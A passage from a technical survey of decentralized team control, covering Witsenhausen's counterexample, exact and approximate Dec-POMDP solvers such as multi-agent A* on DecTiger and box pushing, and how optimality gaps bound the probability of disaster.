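Their algorithm also has an error bound. The planner cannot examine every situation the team might reach, so it works with a sample of them, each represented as a probability distribution over states and histories. The bound on the optimality gap is proportional to the largest distance between any reachable situation and the nearest one in the sample, so a denser sample gives a better guarantee. But in a hierarchical version of DecTiger with six steps and no discounting, guaranteeing a gap of at most one point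 would require a distance of about 0.0002, on a scale where two completely different distributions are 2 apart.

Even with the hierarchy, computation grows exponentially with the number of agents and steps. The guarantee also requires every link in the chain to work instantly and without loss.

### Witsenhausen's problem

In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with only two controllers, each making one decision. Nobody has found its exact solution in general, but researchers have proved results about how closely they can approximate it. The problem therefore shows that a policy can be proved near-optimal even when the optimal policy is unknown.

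The state is a single number, X₀, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees X₀ exactly and adds a number U₁ to it, giving X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The second controller sees only Y = X₁ + N, where N is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. It subtracts a number U₂, leaving X₂ = X₁ − U₂. The team wants to finish close to zero without much effort from the first controller, so it minimises the expected cost

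J = k² E[U₁²] + E[X₂²]

The constant k sets how heavily the first controller's action counts towards the team's cost. The second controller's action adds nothing to the cost, but that controller has only noisy information, while the first has perfect information. Since the team minimises cost, the optimality gap here is the cost of a policy minus the lowest possible cost.

Witsenhausen's problem has a linear system, quadratic costs and Gaussian randomness. With a single controller, the best rule for such a problem is always linear, meaning that the action is a constant multiple of the estimated state. Ho and Chu later proved the same for teams in which any controller whose observations depend on another's action also knows what the other knew. Witsenhausen's second controller does not know X₀, and he showed that in this case linear rules are not always best. If the second controller also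 learned X₀, as in a chain of command, the first could do nothing, the second could subtract X₀, and the cost would be zero.

Researchers usually compare solutions at σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If the first controller does nothing, the second has to estimate X₀ from a noisy measurement, and the cost is 25/26, or about 0.962. If the first controller cancels X₀ completely, the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. The two best linear rules both have a cost of exactly 0.96. One shrinks the state by about 4% and the other by about 96%.

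Witsenhausen's alternative is a step rule. The first controller moves the state to +5 if X₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller then only has to tell +5 from −5. The noise would have to exceed five standard deviations to make +5 look more like −5, which happens about three times in ten million.

The first controller's action therefore changes the state and also conveys the new state to the second controller. Control theorists call this second effect signalling, or implicit communication. The agents have no separate channel, so they communicate through the system they are controlling. Under the step rule, signalling accounts for almost all of the cost. Moving the state to ±5 contributes 0.40423 on average, and the second controller's remaining errors add only about 0.00002.

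A two-step rule spaces its levels farther apart than necessary. It moves a state near zero almost five units, although the second controller could distinguish levels much closer together. A rule with more steps moves the state shorter distances, and sloping each step gently saves a little more effort. Lu and Li (2026) recomputed the cost of the two older rules and ran a numerical search in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. Lee, Lau and Ho had already found a slightly better rule in 2001, and later searches have lowered its cost by less than 0.001.

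| First controller's rule, at σ = 5 and k = 0.2 | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Witsenhausen's two-step rule | 0.404 |
| Lu and Li's search | 0.174 |
| Lee, Lau and Ho's sloping steps | about 0.167 |

The best linear rule therefore has more than five times the cost of the best known rule. This comparison does not show how close the best known rule is to optimal, because a search can stop finding improvements before it reaches the optimum.

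The linear rules illustrate this danger. If either controller's rule is linear, the other's best reply is also linear. Each of the two best linear rules belongs to a pair that neither controller can improve by changing only its own rule. A program that improved one controller at a time could stop at a cost of 0.96 and never find signalling.

The same difficulty affects attempts to solve the problem with equations. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) derives two equations that express each controller's optimal rule in terms of the other's. An optimal pair of rules must satisfy both equations, but the two linear pairs with a cost of 0.96 also satisfy them. The paper also states a theorem that the solution is unique, but this cannot hold for all possible rules at these parameters, since there are at least three solutions.

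### How close can a computed rule get?

To prove that a rule is near-optimal, researchers need a bound on the best possible cost. In *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) derived such a bound and compared it with the cost of simple rules in which the first controller moves the state to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced points. For every k and σ, a rule of this kind has a cost within a constant factor of the optimum. Numerically, the factor is at most 8.

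Linear rules have no such guarantee. Mitter and Sahai had already shown that evenly spaced steps can beat the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor. Grover and colleagues give an example with k = 0.01 and σ = 500, where the best linear rule costs about 1. Their rule places the points 9.92 apart, and its cost has two parts:

- The first controller moves the state by at most 4.96. The average squared distance is about 9.92²/12 = 8.2, which costs 8.2 × 10^−4 after multiplying by k².
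- The second controller picks the wrong point if the noise exceeds 4.96 in either direction, which happens about seven times in ten million. The resulting errors cost about 6.7 × 10^−5.

The first part would grow if the points were further apart, and the second if they were closer together. The total is 8.894 × 10^−4, and no rule can have a cost below 3.170 × 10^−4. The rule's cost is therefore less than three times the optimum, and its optimality gap is at most about 0.0006, even though nobody knows the optimal rule.

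At other parameters, a factor of 8 may leave a lot of room for improvement. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2015), in *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies*, proved that a planner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. They divide the range of each controller's observations into a finite number of cells and require the controller to take the same action throughout each cell. The actions also come from a finite grid. The resulting problem is finite, so a computer can solve it by trying every combination.

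The proof has two main steps. First, any rule, however irregular, can be replaced by a continuous rule with almost the same cost. Second, a continuous rule takes nearly the same action throughout a small cell, so using one constant action per cell changes the cost very little. As the cells shrink, the cost of the best cell-based policy converges to the optimum, so for any ε, a fine enough grid gives an ε-optimal policy.

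The obstacle is computing time, which typically grows at least exponentially with the size of the finite problem, as Saldi and colleagues note. They also give no general formula for how fine the grid must be, although they suggest one could follow from a proof that the optimal rules are smooth.

### Why the discrete version is hard

There may be no fast way to solve the finite problems in general, because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in the 1980s that finding the optimal policy for a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete. In this version, all quantities are whole numbers, and the input specifies the probabilities of the starting state and the noise, which are Gaussian in the original problem. The discrete version is in NP, and not only in NEXP, because each controller acts once, so a proposed pair of rules is short enough to check in polynomial time.

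Approximate solutions to the discrete version are hard to find too. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (Olshevsky, 2019) constructs cases with n possible starting states and at most n² possible noise values. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of n^(2−δ) of the optimum, for any δ > 0. For n = 100, this factor approaches 10,000 as δ approaches 0.

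The proof encodes a graph-colouring problem in the noise. Graph colouring means assigning colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. Each point becomes a possible starting state, and each connection becomes a pair of noise values that can make two states look alike.

Suppose that the starting state is 0 or 100, the noise is −50 or +50, and the second controller's errors carry an extremely large penalty. If the first controller does nothing, the second may observe 50 from either state (0 + 50 or 100 − 50) and cannot tell which one produced it. If the first controller moves 100 to 101, the second observes −50 or 50 from one state and 51 or 151 from the other, so it can always tell them apart. Moving both states by the same amount would not help.

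The size of each move corresponds to a colour. Connected states need moves of different sizes, and the first controller should keep the average squared move small. Theorists already knew that finding a colouring with close to the fewest colours is hard, and Olshevsky showed that a good approximate policy would give a good approximate colouring.

He also gives a polynomial-time algorithm, but its guarantee is very weak. For the cases in his proof, it finds a policy whose cost is at most n^11 times the optimum, where n is the number of starting states. With 100 starting states, that factor is 10^22. The best factor that a fast algorithm can guarantee lies somewhere between the two bounds.

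### What happens when the problem changes slightly?

The difficulty of the Gaussian problem depends on the link between the controllers. Grover and colleagues review results for versions with a separate communication channel. Rotkowitz and Lall showed that linear rules are optimal if the channel is extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity. Martins found that linear rules are no longer optimal once the channel is noisy. At any fixed level of channel quality, nonlinear rules can again beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. In some cases, a team that signals through its actions and ignores the channel does better than one that uses the channel with linear rules.

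The difficulty of finding a good policy also depends on how the team measures its performance. Rotkowitz proved that linear rules are optimal, and easy to find, if the aim is to limit the worst ratio of the outcome to the disturbances. This criterion needs no assumptions about probabilities, but Grover and colleagues argue that it can be too cautious. Rules chosen this way must account for combinations of starting state and noise that would never occur in practice, and an engineer who knows even roughly how large the noise is can do much better with a step rule.

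### The exact optimum may have no simple formula

The numerical searches suggest that the optimal rule looks like a staircase with sloping steps. Lu and Li's October 2026 preprint gives a reason why nobody has managed to write that rule down. It identifies exactly when linear rules are optimal and proves that, in all other cases, the first controller's optimal rule cannot have a particular kind of simple description.

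The boundary is a critical value of k for each σ. If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are optimal for every k. If σ is larger, the critical value is

k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²)

where q is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. At σ = 5, q is about 0.019 and k_c is about 1.98. For k at or above this value, signalling costs too much to be worthwhile, and one linear pair of rules is the unique optimum. The usual test case, with k = 0.2, is far below it.

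Below the critical value, no optimal rule for the first controller is "tame". In mathematical logic, a tame function is one that does not change its pattern infinitely often. Polynomials, staircase functions with finitely many steps and neural networks built from standard units are all tame. An endless sine wave is not, because it crosses zero infinitely many times. Beyond some point, a bounded tame function only rises, only falls or stays constant.

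Lu and Li apply this property to the ratio X₁/X₀, which measures how much the first controller shrinks or stretches the state. If a rule is tame, so is its ratio. They prove that the ratio of an optimal rule stays bounded, so if the rule were tame, the ratio would converge as X₀ grows. The optimal X₁ never falls as X₀ rises, but below the critical value the ratio keeps fluctuating and does not converge.

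The proof relies on signalling in extremely rare cases. Suppose the ratio did settle down, so that X₁ was close to αX₀ for all large X₀. When T is very large, a Gaussian variable that exceeds T usually exceeds it only slightly, so nearly all the states above T are close to T. Now add a step to the staircase. The first controller moves every state above T to a single value cT, and the second controller uses cT as its estimate of the state whenever its observation is close to cT.

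In these rare cases, the old rule incurs a penalty of about k²(1 − α)T² and the new one about k²(c − 1)²T². Below the critical value, Lu and Li can always choose c so that the new rule has the lower penalty and the second controller hardly ever mistakes another state for cT, so the old rule was not optimal. The argument works for arbitrarily large T, so the optimal rule can never settle into a straight line.

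Changes this far out have almost no effect on the average cost, as Lu and Li's experiments suggest. They searched for nonlinear rules at 192 combinations of σ and k. They found a rule better than the best linear one at only 39 of the 106 combinations below the critical curve. At the other 67, the improvement may come from states so rare that the search missed it. They found no better rule at any of the 86 combinations above the curve, which agrees with the theorem.

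The proof is new and warrants some caution. Lu and Li say that an AI model helped expand their arguments into detailed derivations, and they ask readers to report any problems. Their theorem concerns only exact optimality, and they state that it "does not assert a positive performance gap for tame approximations".

### Why these results are compatible

Olshevsky proved that good approximations are hard to find for a generalized version of Witsenhausen's problem, while Grover and colleagues found a simple rule for the original problem that is always within a factor of 8 of the optimum. Olshevsky's proof encodes a graph in the noise, which is possible only because the generalized version allows any noise distribution. In the original problem, the noise is always Gaussian and only k and σ change, so it can't encode a graph. Olshevsky notes that NP-hardness results of this kind have no implications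 for the original problem.

The convergence theorem of Saldi and colleagues guarantees that a fine enough grid contains an ε-optimal policy, but it does not bound the time needed to find that policy, which may be exponential. The theorem is therefore also consistent with the hardness results.

The same theorem answers the question that Lu and Li leave open. A policy with a finite number of cells gives the first controller a tame rule, and the optimality gap of such policies can be made arbitrarily small. This holds even where no tame rule is optimal, just as fractions can come arbitrarily close to √2 without equalling it.

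## How close to optimal are the policies that can be computed?

On small problems, a solver can find a joint policy and prove that no other does better. On larger ones, it can find a good policy and compute an upper bound on the optimal value. The policy's optimality gap is at most the difference between that bound and the policy's own value. For four standard test problems at horizons of 50 or 100 steps, this difference ranges from under 1% to about 20% of the upper bound, although these percentages can be misleading.

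### Exact search

Many exact solvers are versions of multi-agent A∗, a search method that Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein introduced in 2005. It searches over partial policies, which specify what the agents do for only the first few steps. For each partial policy, the solver computes an optimistic estimate, a number at least as high as the value of the best complete policy that starts this way. It keeps the policies in a queue, with the highest estimate first, and repeatedly extends the one at the front. The search stops when a complete policy reaches the front, because nothing left in the queue can lead to a higher value.

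DecTiger at horizon 2 shows how this saves work. Nine joint actions are possible at the first step. One way to get an optimistic estimate for each is to assume that the agents share their observations afterwards:

| First joint action | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|
| Both listen | about 10.8 |
| Both open the same door | −17 |
| One listens, the other opens a door | −48 |
| They open different doors | −102 |

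The solver extends "both listen" first. This start has 81 possible completions, and the best of them, listening again, gives a total of −4. That is higher than the estimates for the other eight starts, so the solver can discard the 648 complete policies that begin with them without examining any.

With a looser estimate, the solver can discard fewer starts. If it assumed that the agents could see the tiger after the first step, its estimate for starts in which both agents open the same door would rise to −15 + 20 = 5, and it would have to extend those starts too before ruling them out.

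The original algorithm extended a policy by choosing actions for every history of every agent at once. At the fifth step of DecTiger, each of the two agents has three actions and 16 possible histories, so a partial policy has 3^32, or about 2 × 10^15, extensions. The 2023 solver by Koops and colleagues chooses one action for one history at a time. Each partial policy then has only three extensions, and the solver can discard a bad choice before choosing the remaining actions for that step.

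This solver computes its estimates by assuming that the agents share their observations once, at an early step, and then act separately again. This leaves a shorter Dec-POMDP, which it solves with the same search. If the search hasn't finished after 200 partial policies, the solver stops and uses the highest estimate still in the queue, which is still a valid upper bound. The method suits DecTiger because opening a door resets the problem, so sharing early observations gives the agents little advantage later.

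The solver also merges histories in which the same action is best. For example, if both agents have only listened so far, hearing "left, right" gives an agent the same probabilities for the tiger's position and for what its partner has heard as hearing "right, left". Without merging, the solver runs out of memory on DecTiger at horizon 7.

### How far exact search reaches

With a limit of one hour and 16 GB of memory, Koops and colleagues solved DecTiger up to horizon 12, where the previous record was 6. Their results on other problems vary enormously:

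| Problem | Longest horizon solved exactly |
|---|---|
| DecTiger | 12 |
| Mars rovers | 9 |
| Two robots meeting on a grid | 6 |
| Box pushing | 5 |
| Firefighting with four houses | 4 |
| Recycling robots | 1,500 |
| Sharing a broadcast channel | 2,000 |
| Hotel | 2,000 |

In the last three problems, the number of distinct histories after merging stays constant however long the problem runs, so additional steps add little work. In the others, that number keeps growing, and the solver can finish in a few minutes at one length but fail when the problem is a single step longer.

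A simple policy that a person could have guessed is optimal for DecTiger at horizon 12. Each agent listens twice, then opens the door away from the noises if both came from the same side, and otherwise listens again. This three-step routine is worth about 5.19, and repeating it four times gives 20.76, exactly the optimal value that the solver found. The solver's long search proved that no other policy does better.

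Exact search becomes impractical sooner when agents can make many different observations. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) tested an older implementation of multi-agent A∗ on a navigation problem with about 2,600 states and 279 possible observations per agent. At horizon 10, it ran out of memory within about a minute.

### Bounding the gap without knowing the optimum

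*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗* (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) computes policies for horizons of up to 100 steps. It also computes upper bounds on the optimal value, again by assuming that the agents are better informed than they are.

The solver looks for policies in which each agent remembers only its last few observations. In DecTiger, an agent that remembers three observations needs a table of 383 actions to cover 50 steps. With its full history, it would need about 10^15. The solver searches these smaller policies with multi-agent A*, limiting how many partial policies it extends at each step. Without a limit, it would spend most of its time on short partial policies, because value estimates are most optimistic when a policy leaves many actions unspecified.

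The crudest upper bound assumes that the agents see the full state at every step. In DecTiger, such a team would open the treasure door every time and collect 20 × 50 = 1,000 points over 50 steps, so the bound is almost useless. Assuming that the agents pool their observations gives a tighter bound, but the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon. Koops, Junges and Jansen instead assume that the agents see the state only once every few steps and rely on their own observations in between. The solver can start a new short problem from each revealed state, and the number of these problems is limited.

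The table gives the best policy values and upper bounds from their comparison, along with the value of a team that acts at random.

| Problem and horizon | Random team | Best policy | Upper bound | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, 100 | −120.5 | 2433.5 | 2453.4 | 19.9 |
| DecTiger, 50 | −2311.1 | 81.0 | 101.3 | 20.3 |
| Meeting on a grid, 50 | 12.17 | 40.49 | 47.21 | 6.72 |
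| Mars rovers, 100 | −122.7 | 249.9 | 265.7 | 15.8 |

In the box-pushing problem, a robot can push a small box alone, or two can push a large box together for a larger reward. The best computed policy is within 1% of the optimum. The full-state bound of 2628.1 would have guaranteed only that the policy was within 195 points of optimal.

The upper bound also helps in judging progress. An earlier genetic algorithm, GA-FSC, had found a policy worth 2420.3, which was at most 33.1 points below the optimum. The new policy improves on it by 13.2 points, which is small relative to the policy's total value but removes 40% of the largest possible gap.

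The genetic algorithm produced the best grid policy in the table. Koops and colleagues' quickest settings reached only 37.46, and their more thorough ones ran out of memory. They explain that good policies for this problem require actions that look poor in the short run. Their solver plans only a few steps ahead in detail, so it tends to miss these policies.

Another solver, FB-HSVI (Dibangoye and colleagues, 2016), guarantees an ε-optimal policy. According to Koops and colleagues' 2023 paper, it solved box pushing, Mars rovers and two grid problems to within 0.01 of optimal at horizon 10, a longer horizon than exact search had reached.

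Such a guarantee depends on the correctness of the program that computes it. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) lists two values for box pushing at horizon 10: 223.74 for FB-HSVI and 224.28 for the 2024 solver. The difference of 0.54 is 54 times the ε of 0.01. Unless the two solvers used slightly different versions of the problem, either the guarantee or one of the values is wrong. Koops, Junges and Jansen checked their values with a separate program.

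### What does "percent of optimal" mean?

The size of a gap as a percentage of the upper bound depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale, so the 20% gap for DecTiger does not mean that its policy is far worse than the one for box pushing. Adding 10 points to the reward for every step would not change which policies are best, but it would raise the value of the DecTiger policy to 581.0 and the upper bound to 601.3, reducing the gap from 20% to 3.4%.

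Measuring from a baseline avoids this problem but introduces another, because the result depends on the baseline:

| Baseline for DecTiger at horizon 50 | Value of baseline | Gap as a share of the distance from baseline to upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% |
| Always listening | −100 | 10% |
| Acting at random | −2311.1 | 0.8% |

Using a random team as the baseline makes almost any policy look good in DecTiger, because a random team loses about 46 points per step. A team that only listens and never opens a door covers 92% of the distance from that baseline to the upper bound. In the grid problem, a random team earns some reward by meeting accidentally, so using it as the baseline makes the gap look larger, at 19% instead of 14%.

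Under DecTiger's rewards, the gap of 20.3 points is about what a team loses by listening ten times, or about a fifth of the penalty when one agent meets the tiger alone. The gap does not show whether the policy has agents listen too often or meet the tiger alone too often.

### Local optima

Part of the 20.3-point gap in DecTiger comes from a suboptimal policy rather than a loose bound. A team could repeat the three-step routine, worth 5.19, 15 times and finish with the optimal five-step policy, worth 7.03. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at the start of each round, so the agents can ignore what they heard in earlier rounds. The total is 15 × 5.19 + 7.03, or about 84.9, which is at most 16.4 points below the optimum. Koops and colleagues acknowledge that better policies exist at this horizon for agents that remember four observations, but there are so many such policies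 that their solver does not find the good ones.

The same construction at horizon 20 gives 5 × 5.19 + 7.03, or about 32.98. FB-HSVI found a policy worth 28.75, the 2024 solver reached 29.12, *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) reported 30.37, and Sinha and colleagues reached 31.58. A solver's best policy can therefore be worse than one assembled by hand from shorter solutions.

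Poor solutions often arise because the solver improves one agent at a time, computing its best reply to the others. Nair and colleagues introduced this approach for Dec-POMDPs. The result may be a local optimum, which no agent can improve alone, as with the linear rules in Witsenhausen's problem.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with two agents who each choose between actions a and b:

| | Agent 2 chooses a | Agent 2 chooses b |
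|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses a | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 chooses b | −10 | 6 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing a with probability 0.9. Agent 1's expected reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 for a and −8.4 for b, so it switches to always choosing a. Agent 2's best reply is also a. The team receives 2, and both agents keep choosing a because changing to b alone would lower the reward to −10.

Their remedy is to make the agents temporarily risk-seeking. Instead of the expected reward, each agent maximises

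(1/λ) log E[e^(λX)]

where X is the reward and λ is a positive number. The exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, even unlikely ones. With λ = 1, action a scores about 1.9 and action b about 3.7, so agent 1 switches to b, agent 2 follows, and the team receives 6. The solver gradually reduces λ to zero, so by the end it is maximising the ordinary expected reward. It also changes policies gradually, by mixing each new policy with the old one. Otherwise an agent could drop an action completely after one update, and its partner would have no reason to prepare for it.

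Both changes are necessary in practice. With two memory states per agent, the complete method reaches 120.30 on DecTiger at horizon 100. It reaches only 91.93 without risk-seeking, and −200 without the gradual updates, the same value a team gets by listening at every step.

A team can get stuck there because the solver updates an agent's rule for only one time step at a time. Storing a noise in memory does not help an agent if its later rules ignore the memory, and consulting the memory does not help if it holds no information. Acting on a single noise does not help either, because opening a door while the partner listens has an expected reward of −7.5, compared with −2 for listening. The agents would have to change several rules at once to improve.

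Peralez and colleagues use a different method, simulated annealing, in which the solver sometimes accepts a worse policy, but does so less often as the search goes on. They also reduce the work in each update by choosing the agents' rules for a time step one after another, instead of searching for the best combination all at once. The solver can still find the best combination, because it can judge each choice by the best choices that could follow it. On box pushing at horizon 100, with an hour of computing time, their algorithm reached 2366 when it chose the rules one after another and 1895 when it chose them all at once.

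Best-reply methods remain attractive because they can handle much larger problems. One such method, by You and colleagues, is for systems in which the only uncertainty is the starting state, such as robots crossing a map on which some routes may be blocked. Finding each robot's best reply is a single-agent problem, for which fast solvers exist. The method handles a map with more than 10 million states in about half an hour, but it guarantees only that no robot can do better by changing its policy alone.

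### How much memory do agents need?

Limiting an agent's memory makes its policy smaller but may lower its value. Sinha and colleagues measured this effect by giving each agent a controller with one to four memory states. An agent with one memory state can use only its latest observation and the step number.

| Memory states per agent, at horizon 100 | DecTiger | Box pushing | Mars rovers |
|---|---|---|---|
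| 1 | −123.01 | 2228.57 | 252.63 |
| 2 | 120.30 | 2352.18 | 251.95 |
| 3 | 145.14 | 2410.70 | 253.93 |
| 4 | 152.04 | 2421.33 | not tested |
| Upper bound | 206.4 | 2453.4 | 265.7 |

Memory is essential in DecTiger, where an agent has to know whether two noises came from the same side, but it hardly matters in Mars rovers. A rover can see where it is and whether anyone has already done the experiment there, which is nearly all it needs. The policy without memory is worth more than the 249.9 that FB-HSVI achieved and is at most about 13 points below the optimum.

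The rovers do slightly worse with two memory states than with one. An agent can ignore extra memory, so the best policy with two states must be at least as good as the best with one. The drop shows that the solver stopped at a local optimum.

Sinha and colleagues also say that memory makes little difference in box pushing, but their figures only partly support this. Their policy with four memory states scores 193 points, or almost 9%, more than the one without memory. The policy without memory is also at least 205 points below the optimum, since Koops, Junges and Jansen found a policy with a value of 2433.5.

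Even so, robots without memory do surprisingly well. The robots start in opposite corners, facing each other. Each moves forward, sees the other robot, turns towards the large box and pushes. The problem then resets. If the first robot's initial move fails, it sees an empty square instead of its partner, so it turns to the small box beside it and pushes that for a smaller reward. In each case, the current observation and the step number are enough to choose a sensible action.

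Sinha and colleagues chose the box-pushing and Mars rover problems because these have more possible policies than any others in a standard collection. They conclude that the number of possible policies is a poor measure of difficulty, and that researchers need test problems in which agents have to remember more. A near-optimal result on box pushing is therefore weak evidence that a solver would do well on a problem where old observations matter.

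### Policies learned by trial and error

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which agents learn their policies by trial and error, usually produces no upper bound. Researchers therefore judge a learned policy mainly by comparing it with other policies.

Learning methods give widely varying results on problems that planners can also solve. Peralez and colleagues tested two basic methods: independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats its partners as part of the environment, and advantage actor-critic. On recycling robots at horizon 10, both reached 31.48, close to the planners' 31.86. On DecTiger at horizon 100, independent Q-learning reached −165.42 and actor-critic −184.71, while the best planner reached 170.91. Always listening would give −200, so the learning agents had learned little beyond avoiding the doors.

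Without the planner's result, −165.42 might have seemed a reasonable score on a hard problem. It is far above the random team's −4622.2, and 92% of the way from that score to the upper bound.

If a better policy is known, a policy's gap from the optimum is at least the difference between their values. The reward table can sometimes give a rough upper limit on the gap. In You and colleagues' largest navigation problem, two robots each earn 500 points for reaching their goals and lose points for the distance they travel, so the team's value cannot exceed 1,000. MAPPO, a widely used MARL algorithm, averaged 252.84, while their planner averaged 873.16. MAPPO's gap is therefore between about 620 and 747 points, even though nobody knows the optimum. The planner's gap is at most about 127 points.

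Training results also vary with the seed, a number that determines the random choices made during a run. Different seeds can lead to very different policies. You et al. ran each method ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation. On the same navigation problem, an older planner averaged 531.13 (standard deviation 82.86) and a simple heuristic averaged 516.84 (standard deviation 35.77).

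Confidence intervals help show whether chance could explain this difference. A 95% interval is calculated so that it would contain the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. For ten runs, it extends about 0.72 standard deviations on each side of the average, which gives 472 to 590 for the planner and 491 to 542 for the heuristic. These intervals overlap so much that the experiment does not show which method is better. By contrast, the advantage of You and colleagues' own planner is far too large for chance to explain.

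Peralez and colleagues report the best of three runs for each learning method, and Sinha and colleagues report the best of five starting points for their planner. This is reasonable if the aim is to find one good policy, because an engineer can discard the worse ones, but it overstates what a single run will typically produce. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five about 1.16. The learning methods' scores on DecTiger are poor even though they come from the best of three runs.

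The comparison also depends on how much computing each method receives. You et al. gave the planners up to 10,000 seconds and the learning methods 10,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps. These limits are not equivalent, and longer training might have narrowed the difference. The planners also started with a model of the problem, while the learning agents had to learn how it worked from partial observations and infrequent rewards.

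The choice of measure also affects how methods compare. In most of the problems tested by You and colleagues, independent Q-learning scored higher than MAPPO, which has the stronger reputation. MAPPO's agents tended to take longer routes, which lowered their discounted score. Both methods completed the task in most runs, so comparing success rates would have shown little difference.

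## Does a small loss of expected value mean a small risk of disaster?

A small optimality gap guarantees a small risk of disaster only if the optimal policy is safe and the penalty for a disaster is very large compared with the gap. If the reward leaves out the disaster, the gap does not limit the risk, and a better optimiser can do more harm than a worse one.

### From the optimality gap to the disaster probability

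Suppose that a policy earns an expected task reward T, causes a disaster with probability p, and loses C points in every run that includes a disaster. Its value is

V = T − Cp

The optimal policy has the value T∗ − Cp∗, so an ε-optimal policy satisfies T − Cp ≥ T∗ − Cp∗ − ε. The policy's task reward T cannot exceed some maximum, T_max. Substituting T_max for T and rearranging gives

p ≤ p∗ + (ε + T_max − T∗)/C

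With C = 1,000, T∗ = 95, T_max = 100 and ε = 5, the disaster probability can exceed that of the optimal policy by (5 + 5)/1,000, or one percentage point. A policy can reach this limit by skipping precautions to earn the full 100 points from the task, five more than the optimal policy, while losing ten points to additional disasters. A slow but careful policy that earns 90 points and causes no additional disasters has the same value, so the gap in expected value does not show which policy is safer.

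An engineer who knows the policy's value V can bound the disaster probability p without knowing the optimum. Since T = V + Cp and T is at most T_max, p is at most (T_max − V)/C. If V = 90 in the example, p is at most 1%.

Raising the penalty C tightens the limit if the gap stays fixed in points. But researchers often state the gap as a percentage, and then the gap in points grows with C. The table assumes the task reward lies between 0 and 100, so values range from −C to 100, and keeps T∗ at 95.

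| Penalty C | Largest excess risk, gap of 5 points | Largest excess risk, gap of 1% of the value range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1.0006% |

When the penalty for a disaster is large, it makes up nearly the whole value range, so a gap of 1% of the range allows an excess disaster probability of about 1%. The smallest gap in the solver comparison for long horizons was just under 1% of the upper bound, for box pushing. A gap that size is far too large for a system in which disasters must be extremely rare. To limit the excess risk to one in a million with a gap of 5 points, the penalty C must be 10 million, and the solver must certify its policy to within one part in two million of the value range.

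Keeping the gap fixed in points while C grows also makes the planning problem harder. In the tiling quiz, a near-optimal policy was as hard to find as an optimal one because the penalty was huge. The DecTiger calculation with a discount factor of 0.9 shows the effect on a smaller scale. If the range of rewards were ten times as wide, the planner would have to look 22 steps further ahead to keep the same error, and each agent would have about four million times as many histories.

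### The optimal policy can be dangerous

The inequality limits only the risk beyond p∗, which need not be small. In DecTiger at horizon 3, the optimal policy is the three-step routine in which each agent listens twice and opens a door only if both noises agree. Each agent hears correctly twice with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, hears wrongly twice with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and hears one noise from each side with probability 0.255. With the rewards that Nair and colleagues chose, the last step works out as follows:

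| What happens at the third step | Probability | Reward | Contribution to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.5220 | +20 | 10.44 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 0.3685 | +9 | 3.32 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.13 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.25 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.16 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.03 |

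The contributions add up to 9.19. Listening twice loses 4 points, which leaves a value of 5.19. At least one agent meets the tiger in the last three cases, which together have a probability of 4.45%.

The team can reduce this risk by letting only one agent open a door while the other always listens. The value falls to

−4 + 0.7225 × 9 + 0.0225 × (−101) + 0.255 × (−2) = −0.28

and the risk falls to 2.25%. If both agents always listen, the value is −6 and the risk is zero.

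Letting both agents open only the right-hand door is slightly better than letting only one agent open doors. This policy has a value of −0.24 and a risk of 2.22%. Finding the best policy for a given level of risk is therefore also a joint planning problem, and the obvious way to make a team more cautious may not be the best.

The optimal policy takes a 4.45% risk because the reward table makes the risk worthwhile. Always listening would become better than this policy only if each run in which someone meets the tiger carried an additional penalty of more than about 251 points (11.19/0.0445 ≈ 251), which is more than twice the largest penalty in the table. Bringing a policy closer to optimal does not correct a penalty that is too small.

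The risk also accumulates with repetition. The 12-step policy is proven optimal, but it repeats the same routine four times, and the team meets the tiger at least once in 16.6% of runs (1 − 0.9555⁴). After 15 repetitions, the figure is 49%.

A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a larger risk either. At horizon 3, always listening has a gap of 11.2, and no one meets the tiger. At horizon 2, listening once and then opening a door has a slightly smaller gap, 10.2, but someone meets the tiger in 28% of runs.

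### Limiting the average cost

Instead of setting a penalty, engineers can limit the expected cost and maximise the task reward within that limit. If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, this directly limits the probability of disaster. If the cost varies with the severity of the damage, the average can again hide a disaster. An expected cost of 10 might mean minor damage worth 10 points in every run, or damage worth 1,000 points in one run out of a hundred.

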